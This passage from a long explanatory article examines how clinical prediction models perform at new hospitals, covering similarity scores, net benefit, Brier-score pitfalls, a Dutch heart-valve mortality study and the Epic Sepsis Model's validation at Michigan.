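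The likely reason is that much of this error came from predictions that were too high or too low overall. When the researchers shifted each model's predictions to match the outcome rate in the trial, the error fell by a median of 61% in related pairs and 47% in distantly related ones. The clinicians had graded eligibility, treatment and setting without seeing the outcome rates, and two populations can match on all three while one has a much higher death rate.

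The bowel cancer study by Bertsimas and colleagues is consistent with this. They applied models from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore to patients at other hospitals who had surgery alone. Among patients at Johns Hopkins who had surgery alone, 22% were alive without a recurrence after five years. The average error was below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where 24% to 25% were alive without a recurrence, and nearly 35 points in Graz, where 62% were.

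*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* found a much weaker connection between similarity and performance in patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. It tested a clinical model on one group of patients at a time and used a membership model to measure how much each group differed from the development patients. In twelve groups, the membership model's AUC was at least 0.70, so the patients were clearly different, yet the clinical model still ranked them satisfactorily. The exception was Leeds, where the patients were more similar (membership AUC 0.69) but the clinical model did not rank them satisfactorily.

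Calibration varied widely even among the most dissimilar groups. Two of them had membership AUCs above 0.80. The model's calibration was excellent in one, but it overstated the odds of the outcome about fourfold in the other.

### Whether using the model does harm

To find out whether the models would improve decisions, Gulati and colleagues also calculated each one's *net benefit*, which weighs the patients it correctly selects for treatment against those it selects unnecessarily. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, then among N patients

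Net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / N, where w = t / (1 − t).

The weight w follows from the threshold. A doctor who sets the threshold at a 20% risk is willing to treat four patients who don't need treatment for each one who does, so each unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much as a necessary one.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have the outcome and the threshold is 20%. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and treating everyone gives (100 − 0.25 × 900) / 1,000, or −0.125. A model that selects 200 patients, including 50 who will have the outcome, gives +0.0125. If it ranked patients in the same order but overstated their risks, it might select 400, including 70 who will have the outcome. The net benefit would then be −0.0125, which is worse than treating nobody.

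The researchers called a model potentially harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating nobody, whichever was better. They could assess 132 pairs, at thresholds from half to twice the outcome rate. In 91% of the pairs, the model was potentially harmful at one or more of these thresholds. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic, since a model can be harmful at one threshold and useful at the one doctors use.

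At a threshold equal to the outcome rate, only 8% were harmful. Even a mediocre model usually selects a larger share of the patients who will have the outcome than of those who will not, and at this threshold that is enough to make its net benefit positive. Treating everyone and treating nobody both have a net benefit of zero there, so such a model is better than either.

The researchers then updated the models in three steps. They shifted all the predictions up or down to match the trial's outcome rate, then also corrected the slope, and finally recalculated the weight of every feature.

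| Version of the model | Harmful at half the outcome rate | Harmful at the outcome rate | Harmful at twice the outcome rate | Harmful at any threshold in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Predictions shifted | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| Slope also corrected | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All weights recalculated | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

Correcting the level and the slope produced nearly all of the improvement. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of updating, because the researchers updated and evaluated each model on the same trial data. Updating also requires outcomes from the new population. Correcting the level requires only the local outcome rate, which a hospital may be able to get from its past records, but correcting the slope requires outcomes matched to individual predictions.

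Relatedness was a poor guide to harm. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* found no significant difference in net benefit between related and distantly related pairs overall. In acute coronary syndrome, 8% of models were harmful in related trials and 40% in distantly related trials when the decision threshold was twice the outcome rate, but this comparison rests on 28 pairs.

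Performance on the new patients was more informative. Gulati and colleagues found that 97% of models with an AUC below 0.7 on the new patients were harmful at some threshold, compared with 65% of those with a higher AUC.

A model can also be well calibrated in a new population but of little use there. Bertsimas and colleagues found that the Graz model was well calibrated for surgery-only patients at the Cleveland Clinic, the hospital with the most similar recurrence rate. But it predicted a risk between 20% and 45% for nearly everyone, and over most thresholds its net benefit was about the same as that of treating every patient.

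## Numerical similarity scores between hospital datasets

Assigning the Tufts grades required clinicians who knew each disease well and criteria specific to it. Calculating a score from two datasets requires neither, because software can compare patients' records the same way whether the disease is sepsis or kidney failure.

### Four scores and how they work

To build a *membership model*, an analyst pools the two datasets, labels each patient with their dataset of origin, and trains a classifier to predict that label. The score is the classifier's AUC on held-out patients, which ranges from 0.5 if it cannot tell the datasets apart to 1 if it separates them perfectly. The method accounts for combinations of features, but a single trivial difference, such as a blood test recorded in different units, can push the AUC to 1.

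*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) starts from a rule, called a kernel, that gives any two patients a similarity. The usual kernel gives 1 to identical patients and falls towards 0 as their measurements diverge. The analyst averages the similarity over pairs of patients within each dataset, and over pairs with one patient from each. In its squared form,

MMD = average within the first + average within the second − 2 × average across the two.

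If the datasets are alike, patients resemble those in the other dataset as much as those in their own, and the result is about zero.

The *population stability index* (PSI) deals with one feature at a time. The analyst divides the development patients into ten equal groups by the value of the feature, then counts the share of new patients in each range. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the two shares in range i,

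PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

By convention, a value below 0.10 counts as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a moderate shift, and anything above 0.25 as a substantial one.

These three scores are easy to calculate for the imaginary hospitals used earlier, where 80% of the development population was younger and 20% was older. The MMD below uses a kernel that equals 1 when two patients are in the same age group and 0 otherwise.

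| | Hospital A (20% younger) | Hospital with 95% younger | Hospital B (80% younger, new laboratory test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership model's AUC | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| MMD | 0.72 | 0.045 | 0 |
| PSI | 1.66 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Clinical model's error | Model 2: 10% → 25% | Model 2: 10% → 6.25% | Model 1: 10% → 22% |

All three scores put the hospitals in the same order, and none of them tracks the change in error.

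The fourth score is the *degree of correspondence*, which *The Importance of Being External* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2021) used to compare COVID-19 datasets. The software records the distance between every pair of development patients. For each new patient, it finds the most similar development patient and replaces that patient with the new one. It then measures all the distances again and uses MMD to compare them with the originals. Finally, it shuffles the data many times. The score is the proportion of shuffles that produce a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, so a high score means that substituting the new patients barely changes the pattern of distances.

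The degree of correspondence is therefore a p-value, which makes it an awkward measure of similarity. When two samples come from the same population, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Cabitza and colleagues label scores from 0.21 to 0.4 "slight" similarity and those above 0.8 "essential", but two random samples of one hospital's patients should score below 0.4 about 40% of the time. Like any p-value, the score also depends on the size of the datasets.

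### Kidney injury in six US health systems

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, tried to predict from a score how much performance a model would lose at other health systems. They used 153,821 hospital stays at the University of Kansas Medical Center to build a model that estimates each day whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the next 48 hours. The model adds up the results of many small decision trees. For moderate-to-severe injury, its AUC was 0.81 on later patients in Kansas and between 0.68 and 0.80 when the researchers ran it unchanged at five other health systems.

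Retraining the model on local data avoided much of the loss. For injury of any severity, retraining raised the AUC at one system from 0.71 to 0.83. The researchers traced some of the loss to record-keeping. The second most important feature in Kansas was a particular code for injected vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys, and none of the other systems used that code. The association between haemoglobin and kidney injury also ran in opposite directions at two of the systems, which suggests outcome-relation shift.

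Song and colleagues adapted MMD by calculating it separately for each feature and giving more weight to the features that mattered most to the model. If a hospital lacked a feature, they filled it in with extreme values that were rare in the Kansas data, so that a missing feature raised the score more than an ordinary difference would. This design meets one of the conditions for a useful comparison, that the compared features affect the model's predictions. It does not detect changes in how features occur together or in how they relate to the outcome.

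With the 13 most important features, the correlation between the adjusted score and the loss of AUC was 0.95. The fitted line was

Loss of AUC = −0.018 + 0.344 × score,

so a score of 0.1 predicts a loss of about 0.02 and a score of 0.4 a loss of about 0.12.

The line is based on only five target systems. With five points, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to almost 1. The researchers also chose 13 features because that number gave the highest correlation. With the top feature alone, the correlation was 0.15, and with many more than 13 features it settled at 0.91. The 0.91 is reassuring, but the highest of many correlations is usually an overestimate.

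They then tried each of the six systems as the source, with three types of model, and the correlation exceeded 0.9 for 16 of the 18 models, so the Kansas result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the slope of the line varied between models, with an estimated average of 0.257 and a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.44. At a score of 0.4, those limits correspond to losses of roughly 0.02, which a hospital would probably accept, and 0.16, which it might well reject.

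All 18 models also come from the same six systems, which store their records in a common format, and Song and colleagues did not test the line on a seventh. A new hospital could calculate its score without any outcome data, but the line that converts the score into an expected loss came from hospitals that had such data. A vendor would therefore have to validate its model at several hospitals before offering such a line to another. The study is good evidence that weighted differences in features can rank hospitals within a network by their loss of AUC. It does not provide a dependable forecast for a hospital outside the network, or show whether the predicted risks would be too high or too low.

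Hospitals that can pool their records may be able to avoid part of the loss. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) moved models of antibiotic resistance from Stanford to three other hospitals, and in the worst case shown the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.74. New models trained on data from all four hospitals reached a median AUC of 0.77. Adding the patient's hospital as a feature made almost no difference. All four hospitals contributed training data, so the result does not show how the pooled models would perform at a fifth.

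### COVID-19 diagnosis from blood counts

Cabitza and colleagues tested a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from a routine blood count, age, sex and symptoms. Its development data came from 1,736 patients at two Milan hospitals in the spring of 2020. The table lists the eight external datasets in order of their degree of correspondence with the Milan data. Sensitivity is the share of COVID-19 patients the model identified.

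| Dataset | Patients | Similarity | AUC | Rank by AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Raffaele, Milan (November 2020) | 224 | 0.447 | 0.89 | 3 | 85% |
| Bergamo, Italy | 249 | 0.445 | 0.98 | 1 | 84% |
| Albert Einstein, São Paulo | 2,335 | 0.444 | 0.83 | 5 | 31% |
| Desio, Italy | 337 | 0.439 | 0.97 | 2 | 91% |
| Sírio-Libanês, São Paulo | 345 | 0.348 | 0.80 | 6 | 37% |
| Fleury clinics, Brazil | 1,301 | 0.341 | 0.75 | 7 | 29% |
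| Addis Ababa, Ethiopia | 400 | 0.323 | 0.87 | 4 | 66% |
| Cartagena, Spain | 120 | 0.315 | 0.66 | 8 | 60% |

The rankings by similarity and by AUC agree fairly well. The four most similar datasets have an average AUC of 0.92, against 0.77 for the other four, and the correlation between similarity and AUC is 0.74. But with only eight datasets, the confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.95. Leaving out the small Spanish dataset lowers the correlation to 0.64, which is no longer statistically significant. Similarity's correlations with net benefit and with the Brier score are not significant even with all eight datasets.

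The similarity score did not reveal the model's failure at the Albert Einstein hospital. The hospital's score is almost identical to Bergamo's, but the model found 31% of COVID-19 patients there and 84% in Bergamo. The Brazilian patients were younger, and none of the three Brazilian datasets recorded symptoms, which were among the model's most important features. Addis Ababa is closer to a false alarm, because it has the second-lowest similarity score but a good AUC. A conventional significance test would not have helped. Every score in the table is far above 0.05, so the test would have found no difference between the Milan data and any of the eight datasets, including those where the model missed most of the cases.

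Some of the differences in AUC may also come from how the researchers assembled the data. *External validation of Machine Learning models for COVID-19 detection* (Campagner, Carobene and Cabitza, 2021) describes the Desio and Bergamo datasets in more detail. In both, the patients without COVID-19 had come to the emergency department in 2019, before the pandemic. They were probably easier to tell apart from COVID-19 patients than people with similar complaints in 2020 would have been. In Desio, 48% of patients had an entry for symptoms, always "yes", and 48% had COVID-19. If staff recorded symptoms only for the COVID-19 patients, the entry partly revealed the diagnosis. In Addis Ababa, age was missing for every patient without COVID-19.

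Before the external tests, Cabitza and colleagues split the Milan data at random 100 times to measure how strongly the model's performance depended on similarity. The correlation was 0.38, and a rise in similarity from 0 to 1 was associated with a gain of only 3 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy in patients with and without the disease. The mean similarity was 0.43, with a confidence interval of ±0.06. For 100 splits, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.3, as expected of a p-value when there is no real difference. Random splits of one dataset therefore varied in similarity by much more than the 0.13 between the top and bottom of the table.

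The two Milan hospitals that supplied the development data were quite different. San Raffaele had wards dedicated to COVID-19, while Galeazzi is an orthopaedic hospital where COVID-19 was mostly a secondary diagnosis. In *Sharing reliable information worldwide*, Pennestri, Cabitza and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained at two such hospitals may give very different predictions even though the hospitals are less than 20 km apart. Their position paper contains no comparison of its own. In the study it cites on this point, Campagner, Carobene and Cabitza trained models on both hospitals' patients together and obtained an average AUC of 0.95 in Desio and Bergamo.

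A small experiment by Cabitza and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They trained the model on San Raffaele's patients from March and April 2020 and tested it on two other groups. For 235 San Raffaele patients from May, the similarity was 0.43 and the accuracy 82%. For 58 Galeazzi patients, the similarity was 0.1 and the accuracy 70%. Similarity and accuracy fell together, and the case shows that geographic distance is a poor substitute for comparing patients. But with only 58 patients, the Galeazzi accuracy has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the gap in accuracy could still be due to chance.

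### Sepsis detection in five Italian cohorts

Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, reused the degree of correspondence for models that detect sepsis from blood tests. They trained the models on 1,809 emergency patients in Palermo, 4.6% of whom had sepsis, and tested them on five other cohorts, where the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. The results below are for the model that did best in Palermo.

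| Cohort | Patients | With sepsis | Similarity | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udine, emergency | 938 | 6.7% | Lowest | Poor net benefit, otherwise acceptable or better |
| Galeazzi, intensive care | 100 | 6% | Second lowest | Low net benefit, many false alerts |
| Arezzo, emergency | 308 | 24.7% | Higher | Acceptable or better throughout |
| Palermo, intensive care | 75 | 29% | Higher | Acceptable or better throughout |
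| Padua, intensive care | 2,114 | 33.5% | Higher | Acceptable or better throughout |

The model was least useful in the two least similar cohorts, but these also had by far the lowest rates of sepsis, which alone could explain the poor net benefit. Suppose a model detects 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. At the 50% threshold that Campagner and colleagues used, one false alert cancels one detected case. Per patient with sepsis, the net benefit would be 0.60 at Padua's rate of sepsis and −0.59 at Udine's, even with the same detection and false-alert rates at both.

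Udine's low similarity is hard to explain. Its cohort, like the training cohort, consisted of emergency patients, few of whom had sepsis. The two hospitals used the same definition of sepsis and the same type of blood analyser. The average level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was 25 mg/L in Udine and 23 in the training data, compared with 94 in Padua. Udine's patients were on average 11 years older than the training patients, but those in the other cohorts were about as old as Udine's. Cohort size cannot be the reason either, because Padua's cohort was larger. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of correspondence does not show which features drive it, so a hospital that received a low score would not know what to investigate.

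The cause of the problem was easier to find at Galeazzi, where the hospital's analyser did not measure monocyte distribution width, the models' most important feature. This feature describes how much certain white blood cells vary in size, and the researchers had to estimate it from the other blood results. Checking which features the hospital recorded would have given the same warning as the similarity score.

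### Lowering the score without improving the model

If dissimilar data caused a model's performance losses, making the data more similar should reduce them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, using a model that predicts death in patients who have sepsis and heart injury. They built it with data from 1,226 patients in MIMIC-IV, an intensive care database from a Boston hospital. They tested it on 962 patients in MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital, and on 280 patients in Nanjing, China.

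The AUC was 0.81 in cross-validation on the development data, 0.82 in MIMIC-III and 0.76 in Nanjing. Only 67 Nanjing patients died, and the confidence interval for that AUC was 0.69 to 0.82, so the apparent loss may be small or large. In Nanjing, the stability index showed a substantial shift in several features, including breathing rate and the SOFA score, which measures organ failure.

The paper's abstract describes the shift in MIMIC-III as minimal, but its figures for SOFA contradict this. At most a quarter of the development patients scored above 6, compared with at least half of those in MIMIC-III. Even with only two ranges, split at 6, the stability index would be at least 0.27, above the threshold for a substantial shift. The AUC still held up, so a warning based on SOFA would have been a false alarm for discrimination, even though SOFA is one of the model's eight features.

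Wang and colleagues then used ranges from the development data to transform the features that had shifted most. This lowered the stability index for most features, but the AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.023. The Brier score improved by up to 0.035. The model had been overestimating the risk of death at both sites, and the transformation may have improved the Brier score by making patients look less ill.

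Part of the overestimation came from how the researchers had trained the model. They had given extra weight to patients who died, a common technique when deaths are the minority, and this inflates predicted risks. When they retrained the model without the extra weight, its Brier score in Nanjing improved by 0.041, more than it had with the transformation, and its AUC barely changed. A comparison of the two populations could not have detected this problem.

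The MIMIC databases also show a limit of treating similarity as a distance, which is the same in both directions. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) compared MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV with eICU, a third intensive care database. The three appeared to overlap on a plot that compresses many features into two dimensions. Yet a model trained on MIMIC-III lost 0.041 to 0.048 of AUC on the other two databases, while one trained on MIMIC-IV lost only 0.010 to 0.018. MMD and the membership model give each pair of datasets a single score, whichever one supplied the training data. They would therefore have scored a move from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV the same as the reverse, although AUC fell at least twice as much in the first case.

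## A heart-valve mortality model in five Dutch hospitals

Each score in the previous section gives one number for a whole dataset, but most hospitals treat some patients who resemble the development population and some who do not. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues score each patient individually and then measure a model's error at each level of similarity. They tried the method on models that predict death after a heart-valve procedure.

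### The patients and the models

In transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI), doctors replace a narrowed heart valve without opening the chest, usually by passing the new valve through an artery in the groin. They use it for patients for whom open surgery is impossible or risky. The 16 Dutch hospitals that perform TAVI report every case to a national registry, and the researchers used data from the five with the most patients. These five hospitals had 10,693 patients, 3.3% of whom died within 30 days.

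The researchers built five logistic regression models, leaving out a different hospital each time. They trained each model on 80% of the records from the other four hospitals, tested it internally on the remaining 20%, and then tested it externally on the hospital they had left out. The features included age, kidney function, lung disease and the route by which the valve reached the heart.

### How an autoencoder scores a patient

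An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses a patient's features into a few numbers and then rebuilds the features from them. There are too few numbers to hold every feature separately, so the network has to rely on patterns among the development patients. For example, high blood creatinine usually goes with poor kidney filtration, so one number can stand for both. If a new patient had high creatinine and good filtration, the network would rebuild at least one of the two values badly.

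The size of such mistakes is the *reconstruction error*, which serves as the dissimilarity score. For a patient with n features, it is usually

Reconstruction error = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where xⱼ is the actual value of feature j and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value.

The researchers prefer the autoencoder to a membership model partly for practical reasons. A developer could train one autoencoder and send it to every hospital considering the mortality model, whereas each new membership model requires the development patients' records. A membership model also learns what separates two datasets, which may not be what makes a patient unusual. In a simulation with two features, a membership model based on logistic regression sometimes gave higher similarity to points further from the development data, while the autoencoder's similarity score fell smoothly with distance. However, this is a weakness of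 logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. A more flexible membership model could draw a curved one.

Autoencoders can also miss unusual patients. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points that are arbitrarily far from its training data, and shows similar failures in non-linear ones. Suppose two features are always equal in the development data. The autoencoder then needs to store only one number per patient, and it can reconstruct a patient with two values of 50 as accurately as a patient with two values of 1. It may therefore fail to flag a patient whose values are extreme but follow the usual pattern.

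Subtle shifts are also hard to detect, as three of the Dutch researchers had found in intensive care data. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) trained autoencoders on one database and used the reconstruction error to pick out patients from another, with an AUC of at least 0.96. But when they trained on patients over 70 and tried to pick out younger patients from the same database, the AUC was only 0.50 in one database and 0.57 in the other. The five Dutch hospitals perform the same procedure and record it in the same format, so many of the differences between them are probably subtle.

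### Why it matters where doctors will use the model

*Targeted validation* argues that a validation study should show how well a model performs in its intended population and setting. The Dutch researchers therefore ask different questions depending on where doctors will use the model.

If only the development hospitals will use the model, the external patients serve to test its robustness. The researchers ask whether the model performs as well as before on external patients matched to the development population, and how quickly its error grows as patients become less similar to that population. Poor predictions for very unusual patients are a limited problem here, because the development hospitals rarely see such patients.

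If the external hospital will use the model, its unusual patients are part of the target population. Ordinary external validation then measures overall performance, and the researchers ask how the error differs between similar and dissimilar patients.

To match the patients, the researchers weight each external patient by their similarity to the development data divided by their similarity to the external data. Patients who are typical of the development hospitals but rare at the external one count for more. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* had already proposed weighting to separate the effect of case mix on discrimination from faults in a model.

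In the earlier example of imaginary hospitals, 20% of hospital A's patients were younger, compared with 80% in the development population, so matching gives each younger patient a weight of 4 and each older one a weight of 0.25. This lowers model 2's error from 25% to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, the same as in development. Hospital B's patients already match the development population, so every weight is 1 and model 1's error stays at 22%. After matching, model 2 is therefore acceptable for use at the development hospitals, but it would still be wrong for 25% of the patients at hospital A.

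Exact matching requires each weight to equal the ratio of that type of patient's frequencies in the two populations. Reconstruction error does not measure these frequencies, so the Dutch matching was probably imperfect. A well-built membership model estimates the ratio directly, an advantage the researchers do not mention in their comparison.

### Results at the five hospitals

The researchers measured error mainly with the Brier score, because a hospital's overall score is the average of its subgroups' scores, weighted by subgroup size.

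The researchers classed a patient as dissimilar if the patient's reconstruction error was above the 90th percentile in the development data, so about a tenth of the development patients would also count as dissimilar.

| Hospital left out | Patients | Died within 30 days | Valve inserted through the groin | Worse than internal test? | Gap after matching | Share of dissimilar patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
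| 1 | 2,672 | 2.8% | 80% | Yes | Reduced or gone | Substantial |
| 2 | 2,203 | 3.2% | 95% | No clear gap | – | Small |
| 3 | 2,141 | 3.8% | 94% | Yes | Reduced or gone | Small |
| 4 | 2,005 | 3.9% | 88% | Yes | Reduced or gone | Substantial |
| 5 | 1,672 | 2.7% | 56% | Yes | Remained | Substantial |

The researchers also divided each hospital's patients into ten equal groups by dissimilarity. The Brier score rose with dissimilarity at all five hospitals. At hospital 4, it rose gradually over the first nine groups and then sharply in the last. When they split the patients into two groups instead, the dissimilar group had a markedly worse score at every hospital.

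Ordinary validation at hospital 4 would suggest that the model transfers poorly. The researchers conclude that the four development hospitals could still use it if they withheld predictions for highly dissimilar patients. Among the external hospitals, they recommend adapting the model at hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where many patients were dissimilar, and consider it usable unchanged at hospitals 2 and 3 if staff flag the few unusual patients.

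These results support scoring patients individually. If dissimilar patients were equally likely to have a better or worse Brier score than similar ones, they would have the worse score at all five hospitals only about 3% of the time. Individual scores also let a hospital list the patients for whom the model may need attention, which a single grade cannot do. Yordanov, Ravelli and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population*, likewise attribute most of the variation in an earlier Dutch TAVI model's performance to differences in case mix.

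### How the death rate affects the Brier score

A worse Brier score does not necessarily mean worse predictions. If a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p, the expected squared gap between prediction and outcome is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term (p − q)² is the model's error. The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty about whether the patient will die, and it remains even if the predicted risk is exactly right. At low risks, it increases almost in proportion to the risk.

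*Validating and updating a risk model for pneumonia* gives a reference value for the Brier score, π(1 − π), which is the score of a model that predicts the average risk π for everyone. This value is 0.029 when 3% of patients die and 0.074 when 8% die, even though such a model is equally uninformative in both groups.

Incorrect predictions can even have a better Brier score than correct ones. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 8% for every patient in two groups, but each patient's true risk is 8% in the first group and 3% in the second. The correct predictions have an expected score of 0.074, and the incorrect ones have a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.032. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, therefore recommends comparing Brier scores only within the same population. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score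 does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, warn that a change in prevalence can alter which of two models scores better.

Dissimilar TAVI patients probably die more often. In *Development and validation of a prediction model for early mortality*, Al‐Farra, Ravelli and colleagues (2022) built a model from 9,144 patients in the same registry. The odds of death were about 5 times as high for patients who were in a critical state before the procedure. They were 2.45 times as high when the valve was inserted through the tip of the heart rather than the groin, which would raise a 3% risk to about 7%. At the five hospitals, only 0.3% of patients were in a critical state, and most had the valve inserted through the groin. An autoencoder is likely to reconstruct the rarer features poorly, so it would tend to class high-risk patients as dissimilar.

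The model of Al‐Farra and colleagues also shows that the Brier score is not very informative when the predicted event is rare. The model ranked patients moderately well, with an AUC of 0.69, but its median Brier score of 0.038 was about the same as the score for predicting the average risk of 4.0% for every patient.

The higher scores among dissimilar patients at the five hospitals could therefore be due mainly to more deaths in that group. The number of deaths in each group would help to settle this, but the researchers do not report it. At hospital 4, each tenth of the patients included about 200 people, of whom eight died on average. Another eight deaths would roughly double the Brier score, so even the sharp rise in the last tenth could reflect a few more deaths among very ill patients.

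The AUC is a better test of whether the model performs differently on unusual patients, because a higher death rate does not by itself change it. In an appendix, the researchers repeat the two-group comparison with the AUC and report that it also shows differences in performance. But the estimates are imprecise, since an AUC of 0.68 in a group of 500 patients with 20 deaths has a standard error of about 0.07.

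The death rate also affects the comparisons between hospitals. Just under 4% of patients died at hospitals 3 and 4, compared with about 3.1% at the hospitals that supplied the development data. That difference alone raises the reference score from 0.030 to about 0.037, so some of the apparent loss would have occurred even if the model had been equally informative there. The matched comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because, if patients' recorded features explain the extra deaths, matching on those features also brings the death rates together.

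### The unexplained gap at hospital 5

In another appendix, the researchers suggest that the relation between features and outcome may differ at hospital 5. Its mortality was 2.7%, against 3.4% at the other four hospitals, and matching raised it only to 2.8%. Patients with the same recorded features seem to have had a lower risk there.

This explanation implies that the Brier score should have been better at hospital 5, but it was worse. Predicting an average risk of 3.4% when the true risk is 2.8% adds only about 0.00004 to the score, while the lower death rate reduces the reference score by nearly 0.006. The worse score may be due to chance, since the hospital had only about 45 deaths and the internal test set was also small. For groups of this size, the standard error of a Brier score is about 0.004. The difference in mortality could also be due to chance.

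An outcome-relation shift at hospital 5 is still possible. Only 56% of its patients had the valve inserted through the groin, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. If the other hospitals use routes other than the groin mainly for patients with diseased arteries, those routes are a sign of poor health there. At hospital 5, where they are more common, they may be a much weaker sign. A model trained at the other hospitals would then overstate the risk for many of the hospital 5 patients treated through these routes. An autoencoder could detect the unusual routes, but not a change in how they relate to risk.

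Research on the whole registry suggests that predictions are commonly too high or too low overall. *An integrated approach to geographic validation helped scrutinize prediction model performance* (2023) tested a TAVI model at each of the 16 hospitals after building it on the other 15. The AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.79, but an estimated 0% of this variation was due to real differences between hospitals. For the calibration intercept, which measures whether predictions are too high or too low overall, the estimate was 74%. Yordanov and colleagues later found miscalibration at 7 of the 16 hospitals, where mortality ranged from 1.2% to 5.8%. The Brier score is poor at detecting such errors, as the tiny penalty at hospital 5 illustrates.

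### What a hospital could have known without outcomes

A hospital could have used the autoencoder to count its dissimilar patients before recording any deaths. If a substantial share had been treated as a warning, the check would have flagged hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where the Brier score was worse than in the internal test, and passed hospital 2, where there was no clear difference. It would also have passed hospital 3, where the score was worse, and this would be a missed failure unless the hospital's higher death rate explains the worse score. Four correct results out of five are encouraging, but five hospitals are too few to establish how often the check would work.

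The warning would have been the same at hospitals 4 and 5. Yet matching accounted for at least part of the gap at hospital 4 but not at hospital 5, and the researchers could discover this only because the registry had recorded who died. They also needed the deaths to learn that the Brier score at hospital 4 rose sharply in the last tenth of patients. The reconstruction errors alone ranked the hospital's patients by dissimilarity but did not show where in that ranking the model's predictions might become unreliable.

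## Two sepsis alerts in new hospitals

Sepsis does not mean the same thing at every hospital, unlike death within 30 days, the outcome in the Dutch heart-valve study. The systematic review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* reports that the choice of definition affects how many patients count as having sepsis and how hard it is to predict, because some definitions set its onset earlier than others. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) reports that even small variations within one definition can markedly change a model's performance.

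Two models that alert hospital staff to sepsis had very different results in new hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model ranked patients much less well than its vendor had reported. Duke University's Sepsis Watch ranked them well in emergency departments quite unlike the hospital where Duke had developed it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic records software to hospitals and supplies a sepsis model with it. The first version is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic developed it using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

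*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at another health system, the University of Michigan's. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the 38,455 hospitalizations studied, and the model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (Malcom), an article from the university's medical centre.

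At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues also counted the patients an alert could have helped most, those with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 such patients, or 7% of everyone with sepsis.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alerts, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the model would also miss more cases at a higher threshold, and changing the threshold could not improve the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. The company also told TechTarget that clinicians recognize many septic patients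 themselves and that the model is meant to find the harder cases early.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

Epic and the Michigan researchers identified septic patients differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic had counted all cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But billing practices differ between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases.

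The Michigan team counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Singh said the two groups disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, but did not say that Epic's analysis was wrong. Dutta and colleagues cite a validation elsewhere that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and obtained an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, though its patients were also different.

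In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of timing. They assigned each of 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations the highest score the model had produced by a cut-off, then repeated this with other cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

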